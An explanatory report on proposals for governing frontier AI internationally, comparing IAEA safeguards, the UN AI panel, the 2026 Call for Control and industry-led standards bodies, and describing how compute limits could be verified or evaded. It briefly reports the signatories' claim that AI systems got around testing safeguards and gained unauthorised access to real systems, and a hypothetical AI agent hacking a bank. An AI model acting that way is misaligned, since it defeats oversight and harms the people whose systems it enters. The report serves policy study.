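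Forethought replies that allies would have a say in only a few decisions and the United States would run the project from day to day. This would certainly make the project faster, but the list of major decisions includes choosing a contractor and deploying a model, where delay does the most harm. The project could copy the 60-day rule and let a smaller majority decide after that, but the allies would then lose some of the influence that was supposed to justify their joining.

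### Why the country in front would agree

In 1964 the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose partners because a system imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda, and because other countries had to agree to ground stations and radio frequencies. An AI developer needs much less permission from other countries; ChatGPT, for example, spread to most of the world without a treaty.

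Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more in AI than it did in space. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and many leading researchers are foreign. Allies could also share the cost, which matters if MacAskill is right that a single training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If persuasion failed, allies could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival together, as European countries did in aircraft with Airbus.

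These threats would hurt the countries that made them. The Netherlands relies on American protection, and ASML relies on American parts and customers. MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little if it kept control of nearly everything. Such a small concession makes agreement more likely but also limits what the allies would gain.

The United States gave up long-term influence over Intelsat in return for speed and early control, when everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make that trade. In June 2026 the US government cut off allies along with everyone else from Anthropic's newest models, which suggests that it does not yet consider shared control worth accepting.

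A company in the lead has even less to gain. The project would own the models that its contractors built, and a two-thirds majority would decide whether any company could sell them. A developer that was behind might welcome a guaranteed contract and much larger training runs, but the leader would hand over its most valuable asset to compete for work it already does. If it lost the contract, it would have to stop building frontier models. It would probably join only if its home government required it to.

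## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an AI inspectorate

An inspectorate would require less of a leading AI developer than a jointly owned project would. The company would keep its models and profits, and outsiders would check how it trains and guards the models. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which has about 180 member states and checks that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons.

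### Who sits on the board in Vienna

All IAEA members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. For the rest of the year, a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most decisions. It approves inspection agreements, sends the budget to the conference, picks the director general subject to the conference's approval, and judges whether a country has broken its agreement.

The agency's 1956 statute sets out two ways to fill the board's seats. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If those ten leave any of eight world regions without a seat, the board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice this accounts for 13 seats, and the usual holders include the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Japan and South Africa. The General Conference elects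 the other 22 governments for two-year terms, 11 each year.

| Region | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| Rotating among regions of Africa, Asia and the Pacific | 2 |
| North America | 0 |

North America needs no elected seats because the United States and Canada normally have designated ones. An elected country such as Ghana usually has to leave the board when its term ends, but the board can designate the same country every year, as it does with France.

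Governors act on their governments' instructions, and each has one vote. The budget needs two thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. If all 35 governors vote, 18 can pass an ordinary decision and 24 can pass a budget. The 22 elected members could therefore find a country in breach over the objections of all 13 designated members, but any 12 members can block a budget. Abstentions don't count as votes, so a decision can pass with the support of less than half the board. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions.

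The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, which totals a little over €400 million a year, but has only one vote. In 1982, the United States protested the General Conference's rejection of Israel's credentials by walking out and withholding money until the following year.

### A false declaration from North Korea

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declaration. If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If inspectors find 103 kg, the country has to explain the missing 2 kg. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The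 agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. That May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and wiped the equipment with cloths to pick up traces. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that North Korea said came from separating it.

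The agency therefore knew the declaration was false, but it could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like disguised waste stores, where further samples might have settled the question. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions.

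After referring North Korea to the Security Council, the agency had little power left. It can cut off technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but only the council can impose sanctions that every country must obey, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. In May 1993 the council called on North Korea to reconsider its planned withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. The next year North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past nuclear activity, and then it left the agency.

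A deal with the United States froze the reactor for eight years. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The council imposed broad sanctions that month, 13 years after the board had referred the case to it.

Inspectors also depend heavily on what a country declares. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site the agency visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

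### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence. It would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could track chips and electricity to find such projects. They wanted it to deal only with catastrophic risks and to let individual countries decide other questions, such as what a chatbot may say. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted they did not know how to arrange this. OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments followed within days. The proposal did not name any members of the authority or give anyone a vote, including companies.

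In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) divided the work among four bodies. They wanted the scientific Commission on Frontier AI to have members from many regions but warned that broad political representation might make agreement harder. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models. It offers the least representation because it would choose people for their skill. The Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to AI much as Gavi, an international partnership, does with vaccines, and it could reward countries that accept safety rules with access.

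The inspectorate is the fourth body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set standards, help national regulators adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The mildest form of monitoring would have countries report on themselves, as the Paris climate agreement does. A stricter form would follow the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits whether governments have adopted good safety rules and enforce them. The most intrusive form would involve finding and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder with each step.

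Governments, companies, academics and civil society could all take part in these bodies, and the Governance Organization could have only governments as members or a mixture of these groups. Companies might therefore get votes, but Ho and colleagues did not set out a voting rule. AI developers were already close to the design work, since three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI.

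Trager and colleagues (2023) gave companies a smaller role. Under their certification scheme, each country would regulate the companies on its territory. Suppose the certifying body, the International AI Organization, found that Brazil's regulator did not check models before release. Brazil would lose its certificate, certified countries would stop importing goods and services that rely on Brazilian AI, and they could refuse to sell Brazil advanced chips. Brazilian developers would have a strong reason to ask their government for better regulation. States would be the members, and a company could influence the organisation only through a government or by giving advice.

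Aviation already works somewhat like this, because a country can close its airspace to airlines from places with poor safety oversight. Trade pressure would work best on the countries least likely to build a dangerous model, and it would be much weaker against the United States. If the United States failed an audit, Malawi would have to ban ChatGPT and Claude, and would probably suffer more than either company. For the threat to work, large markets such as the European Union, India and Japan would have to act together, and they could not replace the American models quickly.

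### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026

On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a new task for the organisation in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that an international body should help to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible for the world to slow them down. They again named no members, and they did not say what would trigger a slowdown or how many votes it would need. "Leading AI efforts" could refer to companies or to countries. If companies were the members, American companies would hold most of the votes.

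The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that the call is in tension with OpenAI's own goals, listed in the same post. One goal is an automated AI researcher, which would speed up the process that the organisation might have to slow. In September Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. His article, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. He wanted the laboratories to write voluntary standards together until governments acted.

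Anthropic has set out its position in several documents, which are not fully consistent. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* welcomed the idea of an option to slow or pause development. The company expected to use it if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left all three questions open. The third matters most here because whoever settles disputes would have real power over the company.

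Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US government, was much more specific about national regulation. A national agency could seek fines, bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. People abroad would benefit if the agency stopped a dangerous release, but they would have no say in choosing its officials. Other countries could copy the framework for their own agencies.

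Internationally, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to share chips and deny them to adversaries. It could later admit countries less similar to the first members if they met its standards. Every country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the other members could not outvote the United States or give Anthropic orders. Malawi, which holds competitive elections, could presumably join early, while Vietnam, a one-party state, would have to wait. Until Vietnam joined, it would be affected by the coalition's rules without having a part in making them.

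Anthropic's *Policy* page similarly leaves international agreements to governments and argues that elected governments should shape the rules. It says the company joins international efforts partly to give more people around the world a say. Its examples are an EU code of practice, an international management standard and an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, none of which gives the public a vote.

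*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and had started working with such evaluators by November. An evaluator working inside a company can notice things that no published report would contain. But Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit, and the commitment does not require the involvement of anyone from another country.

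By November, Amodei considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still wanted development to go more slowly, and in September he had distinguished slowing down from halting, so this was not a flat reversal. But it is hard to reconcile with the June document, which treated a temporary pause as an option worth having. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. A Chinese official who reads these documents together could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead.

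### Counting plutonium, chips and copies

Nuclear safeguards work because plutonium is scarce, hard to make and easy to measure. An AI inspectorate would have to monitor several quite different things.

| Thing to inspect | What an inspector could check | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight, age and composition | Use an undeclared site |
| AI chips | Number, location, power use and records of their work | Buy chips secretly, or disguise forbidden work as ordinary work |
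| Model weights | Whether a declared copy has changed | Make another copy |
| Training methods | Documents and staff, at most | Remember the method and use it elsewhere |

An inventory check can reveal that 2 kg of plutonium has been stolen from a plant, but it can't reveal that a model's weights have been copied, because the developer still has the original. A copy of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone.

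Chips are the most promising thing for an AI inspectorate to count, because only a few factories can make the best ones and large training runs need many of them. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months and draw about 45 megawatts of electricity. A data center that large is hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

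A stricter rule would be much harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so a smaller cluster poses little threat. But 320 of them, which would fit in a modest computer room, could reach it in three months.

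Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. This is clearly true of a run on 320 chips and much less true of one on 32,000. A determined state could still split a large run among several sites, however. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), likewise thought that scattered computing was much harder to track than nuclear facilities.

At a declared data centre, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that each chip regularly save a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, rerun parts of the training that the developer had declared and check whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer secretly used a fraction *f* of its declared chips for something else, *n* random checks would find at least one of them with probability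 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about 95% for 1% of the chips and 300 checks. These checks would not detect chips kept at an undeclared site.

This is why researchers want several kinds of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the equipment did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. An engineer who reports a secret data centre could make up for much of the missing equipment, but would take a much greater risk in Beijing than in San Francisco.

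Any limit also goes out of date, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in 2040. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and far more laboratories could afford to build it in secret. The inspectorate's board would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would extend inspections to companies and countries that had not expected them when they joined.

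The need to protect secrets makes AI inspections harder. An inspector with access to a developer's computers might be able to steal its main product, whereas one who weighs fuel rods learns little about how to build a reactor. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Automated monitoring, which Ho and colleagues suggested, might help if both sides trusted the machines. The IAEA lets countries reject individual inspectors, which gives them some protection against spies, but Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced staff.

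The harder problem may be political. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), published by the Internet Governance Project, drew on the project's failed hopes for a neutral organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body needed to do, but rival states would not commit to it. More research on chips would not by itself change that. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended a more modest step, in which Washington would use its talks with China to prepare verification measures while national AI institutes build up the technical skills. This could start without a treaty, and it would give countries with institutes, such as Britain and Japan, some part in the work, but would leave out countries without one.

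### Whom the inspectors would inspect

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Every other member must accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons.

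India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its politicians have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. It tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspection. It also regularly holds a designated seat on the IAEA's board. Other countries may conclude that they would benefit from staying out until they are too important to exclude.

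A direct copy of this system would make little sense for AI. It would thoroughly inspect countries such as Kenya and Portugal but let the United States and China choose which data centres to open to inspectors, even though those two countries have the most dangerous models. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the leading AI countries, whereas the IAEA has never been able to inspect the leading nuclear powers without their consent.

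The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Anthropic's example of successful verification, is therefore more apt than the IAEA in one respect. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each side stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years, somewhat like Amodei's embedded evaluators. But the treaty had no board, and West Germans, who lived within range of the missiles, had no vote on its terms. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could make everyone safer in the same way while giving almost nobody a say in its terms.

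The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticised Amodei's coalition, arguing that people who must comply with rules should have some part in shaping them and that the IAEA's safeguards covered rivals as well as friends. It also acknowledged that broad membership does not guarantee verification. Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Biology is in some ways a closer comparison to AI than nuclear technology is, because a dangerous laboratory and an ordinary one can use the same equipment.

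The two approaches could be combined. The United States and China could agree on limits and inspect each other, while a board of more countries received the results, heard complaints from other countries and voted on matters such as access to the models. A country such as Kenya would not see a model's weights, but it would learn whether the inspectors had found a violation, and it could demand an explanation.

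### Rules written by the companies in front

Leading developers would know more than anyone else about what an inspectorate should measure, and they would gain from rules that suited them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. If all developers slow down together, the leader is likely to keep its lead.

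Anthropic's proposed rules only partly support the charge. They would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research, so a start-up would be exempt. But compliance would take the largest share of revenue from companies just above the line. A cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's framework would also require independent evaluators and suggests that the government might assign them at random, which a company trying to write its own rules would be unlikely to propose.

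A cap on training more clearly favors the leading companies. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using current AI that is safe, so American companies could keep selling models they had already trained, while a developer in Bengaluru could never legally train a competitor. Countries without nuclear weapons made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep theirs. The inspectorate could address the complaint about AI by requiring the leading companies to license their existing models abroad at a regulated price, though their shareholders would object.

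The danger of capture is a reason to deny companies a vote, but not to exclude them from discussions. No nuclear company has a vote at the IAEA, and the agency still learns what it needs from them because their governments require them to keep records and admit inspectors. Companies would also try to influence their home governments' delegates, and on most proposals the American delegate would have the most influence. An AI board with the IAEA's voting rule would let the 22 elected governments set the limit on training even if all 13 designated ones voted against it. The United States and China would know before deciding whether to join that they could both lose that vote.

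## The United Nations AI panel and the 2026 call for an international institution

The United Nations has set up a panel of 40 experts who write reports about AI, as well as a recurring meeting where governments discuss it, but no group of governments has yet created an AI inspectorate. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked for a stronger institution. By the end of that month OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their own standards body, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and China had already launched a separate organisation in Shanghai.

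### How the UN chose its 40 experts

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly acted by consensus, but its members had different priorities. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries, stressed training, resources and a real part in the decisions, while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the UN meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

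UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call that October, which drew more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so they do not take instructions from their governments.

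The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow no more than two panel members with the same nationality or the same affiliation, and exclude UN staff. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The UN panel's nationality limit is much stricter than ICANN's regional one. No country can hold more than 5% of the panel's seats, while one region can hold a third of the ICANN board seats that the regional limit covers. The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each, according to a list from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Cabo Verde, with roughly half a million people, has as many members as India. The affiliation limit stops any one company or university from supplying a large share of the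 panel, but it would not stop five AI companies from supplying two people each.

Neither rule lets the public help choose or remove members. But governments approved the list, which no government has done for Anthropic's trustees or the members of Meta's Oversight Board.

### The American objection and the Russian banker

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

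The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She complained that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent way", the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.

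The first complaint is weak, because countries cede no authority to a panel that only writes reports. American officials may have worried that a UN report calling a kind of model dangerous could later help other governments justify restricting American products. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because Guterres narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40 and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. Britain supported the panel but also urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

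Ukraine supported the panel too, but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name without rejecting the other 39, so it abstained. The episode shows a limit of service in a personal capacity, since a member who promises to take no instructions can still depend on a government for a job.

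### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026, less than five months after the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The report reviews existing research to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, reported that the co-chairs saw the document as a common body of evidence for all governments, including the many whose countries have no large AI developer.

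Days later, on 6 and 7 July, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The gain in participation is modest, because countries in the Dialogue only speak and listen. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the session on safe and secure AI, argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, with the panel's next annual report as its starting point.

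The panel can also publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. A brief published on 22 November 2026 covered countries' capacity to test AI for themselves. AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service.

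Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a company. Suppose the next report finds that a popular chatbot refuses dangerous requests in English but often answers them in Hausa. Its developer could ignore the finding, and the governments in New York could only criticise the company. But Nigeria's regulator would have evidence that did not come from the developer, and could use it under Nigerian law. The developer may have replaced the chatbot by the time a yearly report is read, so the briefs may matter more.

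Bengio also chairs a second group of experts, which covers many of the same topics. It produces a regular report on general-purpose AI, commissioned by governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content.

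Countries with a seat on the safety report's advisory panel choose their own representatives, but those representatives cannot decide what the report says. The UN panel's 40 members decide what their report says, but most governments' only role in choosing them was to vote on the list. The UN arrangement is better for the 164 member states that could not nominate anyone to the advisory panel. The safety report began several years earlier and covers a narrower subject, which probably makes it more useful to an engineer.

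### What the Call for Control asked for

On 21 September 2026, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests, each to a different audience.

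The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory. Anthropic, for example, can promise to test its own models, but it can change its mind and cannot oblige Meta to do the same. Mandatory testing therefore depends on laws that the signatories would have to pass.

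The second request was for governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories can do much of this among themselves without outside permission.

The third was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious of the three and also the vaguest, because the signatories did not say who would belong to the institution, how it would vote, who would pay for it or who would set the thresholds. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the institution would convene a meeting under the wording of the Call. It would not necessarily have the power to stop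 the model's release, and the developer's home government could choose not to attend.

Twenty states and the president of the European Commission signed at first. The table groups them by region next to the members of the UN panel, placing Türkiye in the Middle East and Kazakhstan in Asia.

| Region | UN panel members | First states to sign the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | 3 |
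| Africa | 8 | 2 |
| Middle East | 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 0 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

More than half of the first signatories were European. The African signatories were Kenya and South Africa, and those from Asia and the Pacific were Australia, Singapore and Kazakhstan. India, Brazil, Japan and Britain were not on the first list. Another 12 states had joined by 20 November, bringing the total to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), also reprinted from the UN's news service.

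Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, and a later signature from either would have been major news. The Call therefore lacks the support of the home countries of nearly all frontier AI developers. Its supporters have some influence over the industry. The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, Canada is home to the AI developer Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates invests heavily in AI. But none of them committed to using that influence, for example by withholding ASML's machines.

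France, also missing from the first list, had organised a separate statement, the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by late November. Having AI leaders sign is an advantage because they run some of the organisations the statement is about, but that also gives them a reason to keep its wording mild.

### What the Bridgetown summit left undone

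The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, with some people attending online. They left military uses of AI off the agenda.

Guterres called on member states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include common approaches to testing, shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. He wanted governments to develop it within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act.

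The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. A university in Barbados could use such a pool to test how a chatbot handles Bajan, the local creole, but not to train a frontier model.

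Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more than this. An interviewer asked whether a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and that the ability to stop had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could write that condition into its contracts, and it could probably block a foreign service without the company's help. The switch would be less useful against a hacker abroad who had never bought anything in Barbados. It also wouldn't help people who need to keep a service running, as foreigners did when the US government cut them off from Anthropic's newest models in June.

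The summit did not adopt a treaty, binding rules or an international institution. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said beforehand that the proposed framework was neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build national systems. Its non-binding status makes it easier for the United States and China to tolerate, and perhaps to take part in. But a government could also endorse the whole framework and still let its companies release models without outside testing.

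### Three rival routes

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the organisation was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and aimed to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. It had not launched by early December.

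The three companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. But FINRA works because American law makes nearly all brokers join it, and because a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a legal requirement to join, a developer that dislikes a test could leave the new body.

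Only the three founding companies are known to be involved in the planning. They have considered several prominent people for chief executive, but they have not announced seats for foreign governments, users or smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The objection serves Cohere's commercial interest, but it is still a good one. If three companies decide which auditors are acceptable and what a test must include, they can choose a test that is much harder for smaller companies to afford.

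Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

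The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, a government task force adopted its charter on 15 October and received 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers.

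The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committees' first reviews by 31 January. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

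The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and every official on it whom Stan named is American. People abroad have no seat, but they could benefit, because an auditor who finds a dangerous fault in Claude protects users in Jakarta as well as Chicago. The board committees might also give a little influence to directors with foreign experience, such as Anthropic's Vas Narasimhan.

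Both American routes reflect the companies' priorities. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five large developers. Meta's concentrates on cooperation between the companies and the US government and does not discuss whether there should be international cooperation. Google's proposes a federal organisation to which developers would certify their own models. Anthropic's goes furthest internationally, proposing a global standard-setting body that could slow or pause releases. OpenAI has also called for an international body, though the statements compared in the paper deal mostly with American state and federal law.

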